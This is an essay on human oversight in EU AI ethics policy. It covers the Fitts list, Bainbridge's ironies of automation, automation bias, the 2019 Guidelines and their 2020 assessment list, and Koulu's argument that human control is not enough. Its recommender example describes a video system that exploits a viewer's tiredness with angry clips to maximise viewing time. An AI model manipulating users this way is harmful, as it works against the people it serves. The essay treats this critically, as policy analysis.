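# Human Oversight in EU AI Ethics Policy, and Whether Human Control Is Enough

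## What human control of an AI system means

Human oversight of an AI system, or human control, is a person's ability to monitor the system and to change, reject or stop what it does. European policymakers ask for it where software drives a car, reads a medical scan, or helps decide who gets a loan, a benefit or a job. The idea comes from aviation and is decades older than the systems lawmakers now apply it to.

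A loan application shows who is involved. A woman asks her bank for 10,000 euros. The bank's software compares her income, debts and payment record with those of earlier borrowers and gives her 41 points out of 100. The bank requires at least 50, so the software recommends refusal. A clerk opens the file, looks at the score and signs the refusal.

The clerk is the overseer, whose job is to check the system's output and override it if necessary. The applicant is the affected person: the output concerns her, but she cannot operate the system. The company that developed and sold the scoring software is the provider, and the bank that uses it is the deployer. Both terms come from the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. These four have very unequal control over the outcome. The provider chose the data and the scoring method. The bank set the limit of 50 and decides how many files the clerk must clear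 in a day. The clerk controls only the sign-off on each file.

Much of the European debate concerns autonomy, a person's capacity to decide about their own life without coercion, deception or manipulation. In the loan case, the autonomy at stake is mainly the applicant's. She can hardly plan her next step if nobody tells her what counted against her. The clerk, however, has the power to override the software. He may protect her if he uses it well, but it gives her no say of her own.

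A safeguard is necessary if a decision cannot be acceptable without it, and sufficient if it makes the decision acceptable on its own. Working brakes, for example, are necessary for a safe car but not sufficient. So critics who show that human control often fails have not shown that banks can do without it. Even if it is indispensable, as defenders argue, banks may need other safeguards too.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold that an overseer is effective, meaning able to mitigate risk, if and only if four conditions are met. Suppose the applicant's score of 41 points rests on an unpaid phone bill that belongs to the previous tenant of her flat. To correct the mistake, the clerk needs causal power, here an override that changes the bank's answer. He needs epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation, here that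 the bill drove the score and that it is someone else's. He needs self-control, the ability to settle on a course of action and carry it through, which a very dull job can undermine. He also needs fitting intentions, so that he wants to spare applicants a wrongful refusal more than he wants to finish his work on time.

Even an overseer who meets all four conditions may not be a sufficient safeguard. The clerk sees one file at a time, so if the software marks down everyone from one part of town, each refusal may still look reasonable to him. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, treats oversight as one of several complementary measures in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It warns organisations against using oversight to justify defective software.

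### Air traffic control and the Fitts list

For most of the early twentieth century, industrial psychologists selected and trained people to suit the machines. In the 1940s, military needs led psychologists to ask instead how engineers should design machines to suit people. Paul Fitts, who headed the psychology branch of the US Army Air Forces' Aero Medical Laboratory, edited an early volume of this work, *Psychological Research on Equipment Design* (1947). Four years later he and nine other psychologists drew up a research plan for American air traffic control, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951). Early on, they had to decide which tasks should go to people and which to machines, a problem specialists call function allocation.

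They answered with a list of eleven statements, which later writers called the Fitts list, or MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at").

| People did better in 1951 | Machines did better in 1951 |
|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | Reacting fast, and applying great force smoothly |
| Recognising patterns of light or sound | Repetitive, routine work |
| Improvising and adapting procedures | Holding information briefly, then erasing it |
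| Remembering a great deal for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Deductive reasoning, including calculation |
| Inductive reasoning, from cases to a general rule | Doing many things at once |
| Exercising judgment | |

Read literally, the list implies that the tasks on the right should be automated and the rest left to people. Anyone who says today that software should do the sums while a person supplies the judgment is applying the same rule. The loan case shows that the list is out of date, because software that learns from past borrowers who is likely to repay is reasoning from cases to a general rule, which was on the human side in 1951. Fitts and colleagues had written only of "present-day machines", and said that they could not foresee what engineers would build later.

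*Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) surveys the list's critics at length. Most object to the reasoning behind the list more than to its age. Jordan (1963) accepted the facts in the list but thought it was a mistake to compare people with machines at all, because once an engineer describes a person's work in the terms of a machine, a machine can replace the person. Hancock and Scallen (1996) argued that designers never know enough about the situation in advance to assign every task to either a person or a machine. Dekker and Woods (2002) rejected the belief that a machine can take over one part of a job and leave the rest unchanged, because automation changes what the remaining person has to do and so gives that person new weaknesses. Fitts himself came to call the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading".

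De Winter and Dodou nevertheless defend the list, arguing that it is simple and general and describes fairly well which tasks engineers automate. That may make it a good description, but human control depends on whether a person can do the job that is left over, which their argument does not show.

The researchers who divided work between people and machines in 1951 were far more sceptical of human supervision than their reputation suggests. They urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when the machines break down. They asked engineers to consider the reverse, in which machines monitor people and prevent dangerous mistakes. As de Winter and Dodou point out, the researchers also foresaw that a pilot who relies on the autopilot may lose the skill of flying by hand, and that an air traffic controller cannot decide intelligently in an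 emergency without having followed the traffic just before it.

A human controller can reassure the public or make a political point, whether or not they make the system safer. In *Human Control over Automation* (2020), the legal scholar Riikka Koulu retells the historian David Mindell's account of the Apollo programme. American planners wanted astronauts to be visibly in command, partly because this set Apollo apart from a Soviet programme that they portrayed as over-automated.

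### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of what goes wrong with human control of automated systems. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about chemical plants, power stations and cockpits. She used "irony" to mean an outcome directly opposite to the one expected. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) narrows this to a solution that makes the problem bigger.

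A designer who thinks human operators are unreliable will automate as much of their work as possible. The operator is left with the tasks the designer cannot automate. These are often the hard ones, and nobody chose them because people are good at them. Mostly, the operator has to monitor the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automatic system requires skill, which fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, whereas an unpractised one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. Knowledge fades too, because people readily recall only what they use often. The operator also needs to know the plant's current state. Operators who ran a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who has to step in suddenly lacks that understanding. Because the automatic system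 hands over control when something unusual has happened, an operator whose skills have faded must handle a situation that requires more skill than average.

People also struggle to monitor automated systems. Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments that found even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a source of information for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Designers therefore add alarms, but someone then has to notice if an alarm breaks. Managers can make operators keep a written log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

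Bainbridge thought the next irony more serious. A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The computer weighs more factors, faster, than a person can follow, so the operator can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should prevail when the two disagree.

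Her last irony is that the better the automation works, the less often operators intervene, and the more training they need to make up for the missing practice. The first generation of supervisors could rely on skills from their years of manual work, but their successors will not have those skills.

Bainbridge suggested that operators could run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift or practise on simulators, although no simulator can rehearse a fault that nobody has thought of. Designers could also make the computer decide by methods and at a pace that a person can follow, even if this made it less efficient. She argued that failures that unfold within seconds need a reliable automatic response rather than a human one, and that if this is impossible and the consequences of a failure would be unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

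Only some of this applies to a bank clerk. He does not have to watch a dial on which nothing happens, and a delay in his decision will not let a reactor overheat. Bainbridge found people impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure, which supports human review of loans, provided that the bank allows the time. But the clerk can still lose practice, and if he has not assessed an application from scratch for five years, he has little basis for questioning a score of 41. He also still has the impossible task of checking software that the bank bought because it predicts repayment better than clerks do.

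Her paper draws on other people's studies and contains no new experiment, but its argument has held up well. A review three decades later, *The ironies of automation*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable but that the same ironies remained. Sterz and colleagues call the research on AI systems mixed, because people often miss a system's errors but have caught them in some relevant cases.

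### Automation bias, alert fatigue and rubber-stamping

Koulu names boredom, automation bias and alert fatigue among the reasons why people supervise automated systems badly, and goes on to discuss rubber-stamping.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written case descriptions, some of which came with a recommendation from machine-learning software. When the recommendation was wrong and included a short, easily readable explanation, the clinicians made significantly less accurate choices, even though they had the case description in front of them. Software that explains its recommendations may therefore not solve the problem, because a plausible explanation can make a bad recommendation easier to accept.

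Alert fatigue occurs when a system gives so many warnings that the overseer stops attending to them. A hospital doctor whose prescribing software flags every trivial drug interaction may dismiss a serious warning along with the trivial ones. Bainbridge raised a similar concern about control rooms, where many flashing red lights confuse the operator. A provider who adds another warning after each missed error can therefore make oversight worse.

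Rubber-stamping means approving a system's output without assessing it. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and produced debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but according to the EDPS, many passed them on without proper review, under targets that prioritised the number of notices over their accuracy.

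A person can rubber-stamp a system's output without automation bias. The clinicians in the antidepressant experiment presumably trusted the software, but an official with a quota may approve its output without trusting it. Training in the software's limits may help the clinicians, but it will do little for the official as long as the quota remains.

### Is human control enough, and when is it reasonable to demand it?

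In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission proposed addressing AI's threat to autonomy largely through human oversight. Koulu replied that human control is too weak to rely on so heavily. Their disagreement involves two questions that are easy to confuse.

Whether human control is enough depends on what happens to the people affected, such as whether an applicant with an incorrect phone bill on her record gets her loan, and whether people from neighbourhoods with a bad reputation get a fair score. If even a conscientious overseer cannot secure these outcomes, something besides human control is needed.

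The other question is when it is reasonable to demand human control, and from whom. The answer depends partly on the overseer's position. Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together amount to moral responsibility, so a clerk who cannot find out what produced a score of 41 can hardly be blamed if the score is wrong. It may still be reasonable to require the bank to employ someone who can correct a mistaken record, even though this will not fix every fault in the software. That requirement would be hard to defend if the bank gave this person two minutes per file and then held them responsible for the result.

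## The 2019 EU guidelines: from human autonomy to human oversight

On 8 April 2019 the High-Level Expert Group on AI published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The 2019 Guidelines start from people's right to make decisions about their own lives and end with a requirement that humans oversee AI systems. The overseer is usually not the person whose life the system affects, so it matters how the Guidelines get from the right to the requirement.

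### Who wrote the Guidelines

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, set up the group in June 2018 as part of a new strategy on AI. It asked the group for two documents: ethics guidelines for organisations that develop or use AI, and recommendations on policy and investment for the EU and its member states. Smuha, who coordinated the group at the Commission, gives an insider's account in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Many governments and private bodies were already drawing up ethical principles for AI, but the Commission wanted more practical guidance, such as the steps a developer should take to ensure "human autonomy".

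The Commission chose 52 experts from 28 countries for its High-Level Expert Group on AI. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) lists members from Google, IBM, Airbus and Bosch, from consumer and trade union federations, and from universities, among them the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Thomas Metzinger. The group published this draft on 18 December 2018 and received more than 500 comments over six weeks. Smuha reports that some readers found the tone too negative and others too optimistic, and that both the public and the group were split over whether to discuss artificial general intelligence.

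The Guidelines have no legal force. The European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (COM(2019) 168), a policy paper published in response on the day they appeared, supports the group's requirements for trustworthy AI and encourages companies to apply them, but calls the Guidelines "non-binding" and notes that they create no new legal obligations. A bank could legally ignore them as long as it followed data protection law and other existing rules. The EU made human oversight a general duty for high-risk systems only later, in the AI Act.

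### From fundamental rights to an overseer

The High-Level Expert Group on AI begins with human rights, as set out in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and international law. It derives four ethical principles from them: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means roughly that people can understand what a system does and why. The group's draft had based the first principle on the idea that every human being has value simply by being human, so everyone should be free to make choices about their own life. According to the draft, that freedom requires protection from coercion, surveillance, deception and manipulation.

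In the final text, the passage on *Respect for human autonomy* applies this to AI. Systems should not "unjustifiably subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd humans", and should strengthen people's skills instead. The division of tasks between people and AI should leave "meaningful opportunity for human choice". The passage then links this to oversight: "This means securing human oversight over work processes in AI systems."

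"This" refers most naturally to the division of tasks, the problem Fitts and his colleagues addressed with their 1951 list. The inference is reasonable for that problem. If software scores applications and a clerk decides on them, the clerk has a meaningful choice only if he can overrule the score. But the ban on manipulation does not lead to oversight in the same way. An overseer can stop a system from manipulating people if he notices it and wants to stop it, but he may be the person who ordered the manipulation.

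"Work processes" is also ambiguous. The experts go on to say that AI should support people at work and help to create meaningful work, which suggests that they were thinking of employees. On this reading, oversight is meant to protect a clerk whose job would otherwise shrink to pressing a button. But "work processes in AI systems" could also mean whatever the system does, in which case the overseer is supposed to protect everyone the system affects. That is a much bigger claim, since the applicant herself still has no say. The Commission applied the idea broadly but wrote only that oversight "helps" to ensure that an AI system does not undermine human autonomy or cause other harm.

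One example in the draft went from human dignity to autonomy, and from autonomy to informed consent rather than oversight. Informed consent requires that people have enough information to make an educated decision about an AI system. It leaves that decision with the individual, unlike oversight. But the group acknowledged elsewhere in the draft that people on the internet consent without thinking, and oversight at least does not depend on consumers reading the small print.

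The second chapter of the Guidelines turns the four principles into seven requirements. The first is human agency and oversight. The other six cover safe and reliable technology, the handling of personal data, transparency, equal treatment of different groups, effects on society and the environment, and accountability. So the group wanted safeguards besides oversight, though Koulu thinks it relied too heavily on oversight.

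The first requirement has three parts, on fundamental rights, human agency and human oversight. PANELFIT's *Human agency and oversight*, a page of guidance from an EU-funded research project, quotes its opening: AI systems should support "the user's agency", foster fundamental rights and allow for human oversight. The word "user" is a problem because the user isn't always the person the system affects. Somebody who watches videos on a streaming service is its user, but the user of a loan-scoring tool is the clerk or the bank, and the applicant may never see the screen.

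### What the draft kept separate

The High-Level Expert Group on AI's draft guidelines had separate requirements for human oversight and respect for human autonomy. The draft listed its ten requirements in alphabetical order to show that all were equally important. The fourth was "Governance of AI Autonomy (Human oversight)" and the sixth was "Respect for (& Enhancement of) Human Autonomy".

The fourth requirement concerned the machine's autonomy, meaning how much it does without a person. A footnote listed five levels, from a program that only reacts to a stimulus to one that has to understand the rules and conventions of its surroundings. The more autonomous a system was, the more testing and the stricter governance it needed. Under the requirement, people should intervene earlier or more often when a system had a greater effect on society, and someone using a system at work should be free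 to depart from its recommendation.

The sixth requirement concerned personal autonomy. The experts worried about personalised services that steer people's choices through "nudging", and about people handing over more and more decisions to recommender systems, search engines and navigation systems. Their remedy, which did not involve an overseer, was that a system meant to help a user should promote the user's own preferences, intervene only within limits, and serve the user's wellbeing "as explicitly defined by the user".

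The draft's questions for organisations followed the same division. Under oversight, an organisation had to consider what it could do to control the system, including whether a person could take over at each stage, whether there was a stop button, and who was responsible for keeping the system under human control. Under autonomy, it mostly had to consider what users could know, including whether it warned them about nudging and whether they could find out the purpose of an algorithmic decision and the data behind it.

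The final guidelines, published in April 2019, cut the draft's ten requirements to seven and merged respect for human autonomy with human oversight. Merging them makes some sense, because people cannot exercise autonomy if a machine makes every decision. The danger is that an organisation will present control over its machine as respect for the people the machine affects.

The final guidelines also dropped some of the individual's powers. The draft's principle of autonomy gave consumers and users of AI a right to decide whether to be subject to AI decision-making, a right to know they were dealing with AI, and rights to opt out and withdraw. The final passage on autonomy omits this list. The European Commission's version still makes the user's wellbeing "central to the system's functionality", but it omits the words that let users define that wellbeing for themselves. A video company could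 therefore meet this standard while deciding for its viewers what is good for them.

The Communication kept the draft's rule about testing but changed its basis. The draft had based the rule on the independence of the machine. In the Communication, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance must be. The Communication thus accepts that oversight will sometimes be weak and that other measures must then make up for it, which fits badly with the idea that oversight is enough by itself. In its checklist on human intervention in automated decisions, the EDPS (2026) ties oversight to risk instead, and asks for more formal and robust oversight where the danger to people's rights is high.

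### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The draft did not yet contain the three modes of oversight for which the Guidelines are best known. The Commission took them over and defined them in a footnote to its Communication:

- **Human-in-the-loop** means that a person intervenes in every decision cycle of the system. In many cases, the definition adds, this is "neither possible nor desirable".
- **Human-on-the-loop** means that a person can intervene while the system is being designed and monitors it in operation.
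- **Human-in-command** means that a person can oversee the system's whole activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it. That person may decide not to use it in a particular situation, may determine how much discretion people keep while it is in use, or may make sure that somebody can override its decisions.

An organisation can combine all three. A bank may have a clerk who reviews each refusal, a team that monitors the refusal rate and a board that decides whether to use scores at all.

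The group's remark about the loop rules out the view that a person should sign off everything AI does. The definition gives no reasons, but a person cannot intervene in every decision of a system that makes thousands a second. Even where intervention is possible, it may be undesirable, for instance because it delays an urgent decision or because the person makes more mistakes than the software. In its Communication, the European Commission added that supervision should match the stakes, since recommending an unsuitable book is much less dangerous than misdiagnosing cancer.

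The modes describe when a person can act and on how much of the system. Sterz and colleagues call this causal power, one of their four conditions for effective oversight. A clerk who signs 300 refusals a day without reading them still counts as a human in the loop, because the definition does not require the person to know why the software reached its answer, to stay alert or to care about the applicant.

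The Communication also requires that public authorities be able to exercise their own oversight powers. This is a different kind of control, because a regulator does not work for the organisation that runs the system. The three modes do not specify whom the overseer works for, but in practice it will usually be the provider or the deployer.

### A loan score and a video feed

Each mode gives somebody a choice. Comparing the bank's scoring tool with a video service that recommends what to watch next helps show whose autonomy that choice protects.

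| Mode | Loan-scoring tool | Video recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-the-loop | A clerk can change the answer on each application | An employee would have to approve each suggestion before a viewer saw it |
| Human-on-the-loop | Bank staff test the tool before use, then monitor whom it refuses | Engineers choose what the system should maximise, then monitor the results |
| Human-in-command | Managers decide whether to use scores, for which loans, and how far clerks may depart from them | Managers decide whether to recommend videos at all, to whom, and for what purpose |

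In the loan case, putting a clerk in the loop protects his professional judgment first, because he does not have to sign a refusal he thinks is wrong. The applicant benefits only if he uses that freedom to correct her record.

Staff on the loop can see patterns that he cannot. If the tool refuses twice as many people from one part of town as from another with similar incomes, they will see the difference in the monthly figures. But they will miss the woman with the wrong phone bill, because one mistaken record barely changes an average.

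Managers in command have the most power. They can decide that a score should never lead to a refusal without a second look, or that the bank should not score people with very short credit histories. Such decisions may spare many applicants an unfair refusal, but they are still the bank's decisions. To act for herself, the applicant needs to know what counted against her and have a way to get it corrected. In the 2019 framework, these come mainly from transparency, which covers explanations, and accountability, which covers redress.

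The three modes of oversight are harder to apply to the recommender. Suppose a man opens a video app at ten in the evening to find out how to mend a puncture, planning to be in bed by eleven. The company has set its system to maximise viewing time. The system has learned that he keeps watching late at night if it shows him angry clips about politics, so it does, and he turns off his phone at one. He regrets it the next morning, and the same thing happens the following night. The service manipulates him by exploiting his tiredness to get him to do what he had decided not to do. Merely suggesting videos he enjoys would not be manipulation.

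The company, meanwhile, is fully in control. Nobody approves individual suggestions because there are far too many, and the experts thought a human in the loop impossible in cases like this. But the engineers chose viewing time as the goal and can change it at any time. They monitor the results and see viewing time rising, as intended. The managers can switch the system off but see no reason to. Better oversight of this kind might make matters worse for the viewer, because a company that understands its system better can also hold his attention more reliably.

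This company may have misunderstood human-in-command, whose definition includes the system's social and ethical effects. Managers who took that definition seriously might notice the viewers who go to bed two hours late. But noticing the effect would not give them a reason to prevent it, and a company that sells advertising earns more when people watch longer. Sterz and colleagues have good reason to make fitting intentions a condition of effective oversight. If effective oversight by definition includes the will to protect the viewer, this company does not have it, but then the viewer's protection comes from that good will, and the power to intervene is only the means of acting on it.

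In the Guidelines, the principle of autonomy and the part of the first requirement on human agency forbid what the company is doing, however good its oversight is.

The viewer is in the loop in a literal sense, since he intervenes in every cycle by choosing each video he watches. But the system also learns from his clicks, so each time he gives in he teaches it what works on him. A different kind of control would help him. He could turn off automatic play, tell the app to show him no politics after ten, or ask why he is seeing a clip. This is close to what the group had in mind when it asked in the draft for limits on how far a system may intervene.

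The applicant cannot have that kind of control over her loan. If she could adjust her own score, she would raise it, and the score would be useless to the bank. She needs reasons, a correct record and somebody who has to reconsider her case. A human overseer can help provide these, so oversight does more for her than for the viewer.

The Commission's comparison between a bad book recommendation and a missed cancer also works less well for recommenders than it appears. One unsuitable clip wastes three minutes of the viewer's time. The harm comes from hundreds of suggestions over many evenings, so an organisation that bases its level of oversight on the harm from a single mistake will set it too low. Elsewhere in the same Communication, the Commission did ask for particular care where AI affects how people form political opinions.

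### The assessment list and its 2020 revision

The third chapter of the Guidelines is a list of questions for organisations to ask themselves about each requirement. According to a note at the head of the list, reproduced in *Considerations in assessing trustworthy AI*, compliance with the list "is not evidence of legal compliance".

On oversight, an organisation had to work out what level of human control suited its system, who the "human in control" was, and when and with what tools that person could intervene. If the system learned by itself or acted autonomously, the organisation also had to consider how it would detect problems, and whether it had a stop button or another procedure for safely aborting an operation. It then had to say whether aborting would end the process completely, end part of it or hand control to a person.

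A stop button is useful for a robot arm that is about to hit someone, but it helps the loan applicant less. If the bank halts the scoring tool, she waits longer for an answer, and earlier refusals still stand. The button helps the recommender's viewer even less, because his problem arises when the system is working normally and nobody at the company has a reason to press it. Handing control to a person brings back the problem Bainbridge described, in which an operator must take over suddenly without knowing what has been happening.

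The Commission had organisations test the list from 26 June to 1 December 2019. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The High-Level Expert Group on AI also drew on fifty in-depth interviews with companies, and published the resulting *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* on 17 July 2020. It too is voluntary, and organisations fill it in themselves.

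The revision deals with the viewer's problem much more directly. Before the section on oversight, it adds one headed "Human Agency and Autonomy", in which an organisation has to consider whether its system might create attachment, encourage addictive behaviour or manipulate users, and what it has done about each. The organisation also has to consider whether end-users in general may come to rely on the system too much, a question that concerned work processes in 2019. To answer honestly, the video company would now have to think about the man who stays up until one.

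The experts also added the term "subjects" to the list, for people affected by decisions that end-users make with the help of a system. In the bank, the clerk is the end-user and the loan applicant is the subject. Several questions now mention both, including whether each of them knows that an algorithm produced an outcome, and whether the organisation can detect and respond to harmful effects on either. The questions about over-reliance and interference with decisions still mention only end-users, so they protect the clerk's judgment, which in turn helps the applicant.

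In the oversight section, organisations tick which of the three modes they use. The stop button remains, and a new question covers whether overseers have had specific training in how to exercise oversight, which partly addresses the epistemic access that the modes leave out. The section's definition of human-in-the-loop no longer includes the remark that intervention in every cycle is often neither possible nor desirable, so an organisation that reads only this page could easily conclude that human-in-the-loop is the best of the three modes.

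The group also changed the sentence that introduces the first requirement. In 2019 an AI system had to foster fundamental rights and, separately, allow for human oversight. In 2020 it has to uphold fundamental rights, "which should be underpinned by human oversight". The new wording at least makes clear what oversight is for, but it also makes the protection of rights depend more on the overseer.

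None of the oversight questions in the 2020 list covers how much time overseers have for each case, whether they can contradict the system without getting in trouble with their managers, or how many of its errors they catch. A bank could train its clerk, install a stop button and answer every question in the section truthfully while the clerk still signs 300 refusals a day.

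## Riikka Koulu's objection to relying on human control

Riikka Koulu directs the Legal Tech Lab at the University of Helsinki. Her reply to the voluntary Guidelines appeared in April 2020, when the Commission was preparing to follow them with binding law. Koulu thought this was the time to ask whether human control works, because once a statute gives people a right to human oversight, lawyers will argue about whether somebody carried it out correctly and have little room to ask whether it does any good.

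She examines three documents. In its April 2018 strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*, the Commission named a lack of trust and accountability as the main problem with AI. In the 2019 Guidelines, the expert group was more concerned with threats to human autonomy. In its April 2019 Communication, the Commission repeated the group's passage on oversight almost word for word, and linked oversight to the accuracy and explainability of AI systems.

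### Working backwards from the remedy

Koulu uses a method from the political scientist Carol Bacchi called "What's the Problem Represented to Be?" Bacchi argues that a proposed remedy shows what its supporters think is wrong, even if they never say so. A town that responds to bicycle thefts by handing out free locks assumes the problem is careless owners, while a town that hires more police assumes it is thieves. An analyst can work back from the remedy to the problem it assumes, then look for what everyone has left out.

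Koulu examines human oversight and concludes that the Commission and its experts locate the problem in the technology. They write that AI systems "display intelligent behaviour" or may manipulate people, but hardly mention the people who build, buy and configure those systems. People appear mainly as an abstract controller or as someone whose autonomy is in danger. Koulu thinks this revives the division behind the Fitts list, which separates people from machines and puts people in charge. That division leaves out decisions that a person and a program produce together, where nobody can say exactly what each contributed.

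The same assumption narrows the choice of remedies. The Commission's strategy relied on product liability, data protection, cybersecurity and intellectual property law. Koulu would add competition law, because market rules influence what companies build. The video company that keeps its viewer up until one in the morning might change its practices sooner if he could easily switch to a rival.

Some of her evidence about language is weak. She emphasises sentences such as "AI systems should support human autonomy", in which the system is the grammatical subject. But a building code that reads "fire doors must open outwards" does not treat doors as agents, and builders know it is addressed to them. Her choice of documents also matters. Larsson (2021), in *AI in the EU*, discusses a separate definition of AI that the expert group published with the Guidelines, in which AI systems are "designed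 by humans". Koulu is right that developers are hard to find in the three documents she chose, but this may reflect a habit of official prose more than a belief that machines act on their own.

Koulu's main finding rests on the Guidelines' passage about respect for human autonomy, where the experts write that this "means securing human oversight". She comments that this wording "implies that human control is all that is needed to ensure ethical AI systems".

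### Failure in practice and fairness to the overseer

The first of Koulu's two objections is that human control often fails in practice. Besides the research on boredom, automation bias and alert fatigue, she cites the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are unavoidable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on one another. Small faults combine in ways that no simple design choice can prevent, so an operator may do everything right and still face an accident. She also cites the legal scholar Meg Leta Jones, who found that lawmakers tend to respond to problems with automation by putting a person into the loop or taking one out, which tends to backfire.

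Her other objection, which she calls "more fundamental", is that it may be unreasonable to make the controller responsible for ethical AI, given the controller's own legal protection. Koulu gives this objection one sentence here and does not explain what legal protection covers. Presumably she means that controllers have rights too, including a right not to be held responsible for damage they could not realistically prevent. Later she asks how the law can avoid "unfairly" assigning responsibility to the nearest operator, a danger that Madeleine Clare Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

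The objection about failure is made on behalf of the people a system affects, and the objection about responsibility on behalf of the overseer. Either objection can be right when the other is wrong. Suppose a translator checks machine translations of asylum interviews and catches 95 of every 100 serious mistakes. Her control works well, but it would be unfair to discipline her for a mistake she missed because the recording was inaudible. If a trained, well-rested inspector skips his checks to watch football, his control has failed and it is reasonable to blame him. Better screens and more training may therefore reduce failures without settling who should be held responsible for the rest.

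Koulu's concern for the overseer depends on who the overseer is. She acknowledges that she took oversight to refer mainly to operators rather than designers or developers, and that the policy documents did not specify this. In the Guidelines, human-in-command can mean the managers who decide whether to use a system. Managers who bought a faulty system against their engineers' advice cannot complain that they had no control over it. Her objection is much stronger against a law that holds a bank clerk responsible for the software than against one that holds the bank responsible.

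### The sufficiency claim as an argument

Koulu attributes the view that human control is enough to the policy documents but does not set out an argument for it. An argument would need premises like these:

1. The main harm that AI threatens is a loss of human autonomy.
2. A person who is able to intervene in an AI system can prevent that loss.
3. That person will notice when intervention is necessary, and will act.
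4. In doing so, the person will also catch any other harms the system causes.

If all four were true, human control by itself would secure ethical AI.

The premise that loss of autonomy is the main harm is doubtful even by the Commission's own account, since its 2018 strategy also listed safety, criminal misuse, bias and discrimination. If navigation software sends an ambulance to a closed bridge, the patient may die, but nobody has coerced or deceived him. If this counts as a loss of autonomy because death ends the patient's choices, then so does almost every serious harm, and it becomes much harder to believe that one person with an override can prevent it.

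Whether a person can prevent harm depends on where it originates. In *Proceduralizing control and discretion*, Koulu (2020) observes that automation moves decisions "upstream", to the people who set a system's rules in advance. For example, a caseworker in a benefits office may be able to change the result for one family, but she cannot change the software's definition of household income, which has already determined the result for thousands of others.

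Koulu also draws on the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who argues that the effects of algorithmic systems add up, so assessing them one individual at a time is not enough. Suppose all the landlords in a city use the same software to screen tenants. A single refusal does little damage when there are other flats to rent, but a woman with a low score will be refused everywhere. Even if each landlord employs a careful overseer, none of the overseers will see that she cannot rent a flat anywhere in the city.

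Koulu directly attacks the premise that the overseer will notice and act. She gives no figure for how often overseers fail, and much of the research she relies on concerns cockpits and control rooms rather than offices. These limits hardly matter to whether oversight is sufficient, since that would require overseers to succeed nearly always, but they matter a great deal to whether it is worth having. If a caseworker catches 30 out of 100 wrongful refusals, 70 people still go without money they are owed, but 30 get it who otherwise would not. Koulu leaves room for this when she writes that research on human-computer interaction explains when human control "may be worthwhile".

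The last premise, that the overseer will also catch other harms, fails for discrimination. Some American courts use software called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Koulu cites an investigation by the news outlet ProPublica, which reported that COMPAS systematically gave Black defendants higher risk scores than white defendants. Researchers have since argued about what would make such scores fair. ProPublica's reporters could only find the pattern by comparing the scores of many defendants, whereas a judge, like the bank clerk, sees one case at a time. Someone who checks a system's outputs also can't tell whether the provider obtained its data lawfully.

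### A person in control may want the wrong thing

The four premises also leave out what the person in control wants. Koulu does not emphasize this point, but it weakens the claim that human control is enough more than her evidence about attention does, because it applies even to an overseer who never misses anything.

Human control ensures that a person's will is done, but not that it is good. For example, a housing officer might be well trained, have plenty of time and be free to override software that ranks families by how urgently they need a home. He could use that freedom to move families with foreign surnames down the list. Human control would have worked as intended, since a person monitored the system and changed its output, but those families would have been better off without it.

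A defender of human control can reply that people are answerable for what they do. A colleague can report the officer, a court can question him and the town can dismiss him, and none of this would make sense for software. This is a good reason to keep a person responsible for the list. But the families now depend on the colleague, the court and the town, and these extra safeguards would be unnecessary if human control were enough.

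Removing the officer would not necessarily protect the families either. Koulu points out that human prejudice gets into software too, so automated decisions can be as biased and arbitrary as human ones. If the developers trained the program on the officer's old decisions, it may rank families much as he did.

### Did the expert group think oversight was enough?

The claim that human control is enough is false, but it is much less clear that anyone on the expert group believed it. Some of the text supports Koulu. Oversight is the only specific safeguard in the passage on autonomy, and it is part of the first of the seven requirements. She also finds no discussion of whether overseers can do what the group asks of them, when they should intervene, or what expertise they need.

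The rest of the text mostly counts against Koulu. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the web page that introduces the document, trustworthy AI has to be lawful, ethical and robust. The group described each component as "necessary but not sufficient". That alone does not refute Koulu, since someone could believe that oversight satisfies the ethical component and leave the other two to lawyers and engineers. But the group also divided its ethical demands into seven requirements and ranked them equally. Privacy and non-discrimination have their own requirements, which would be odd if oversight were all that was needed.

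The passage on oversight itself is even less favourable to her. Koulu writes that the group presents oversight as "necessary to ensure" that AI does not undermine autonomy. But in the sentence she is paraphrasing, which she soon quotes in full, the group wrote only that oversight "helps", and a measure can help without being necessary, let alone sufficient.

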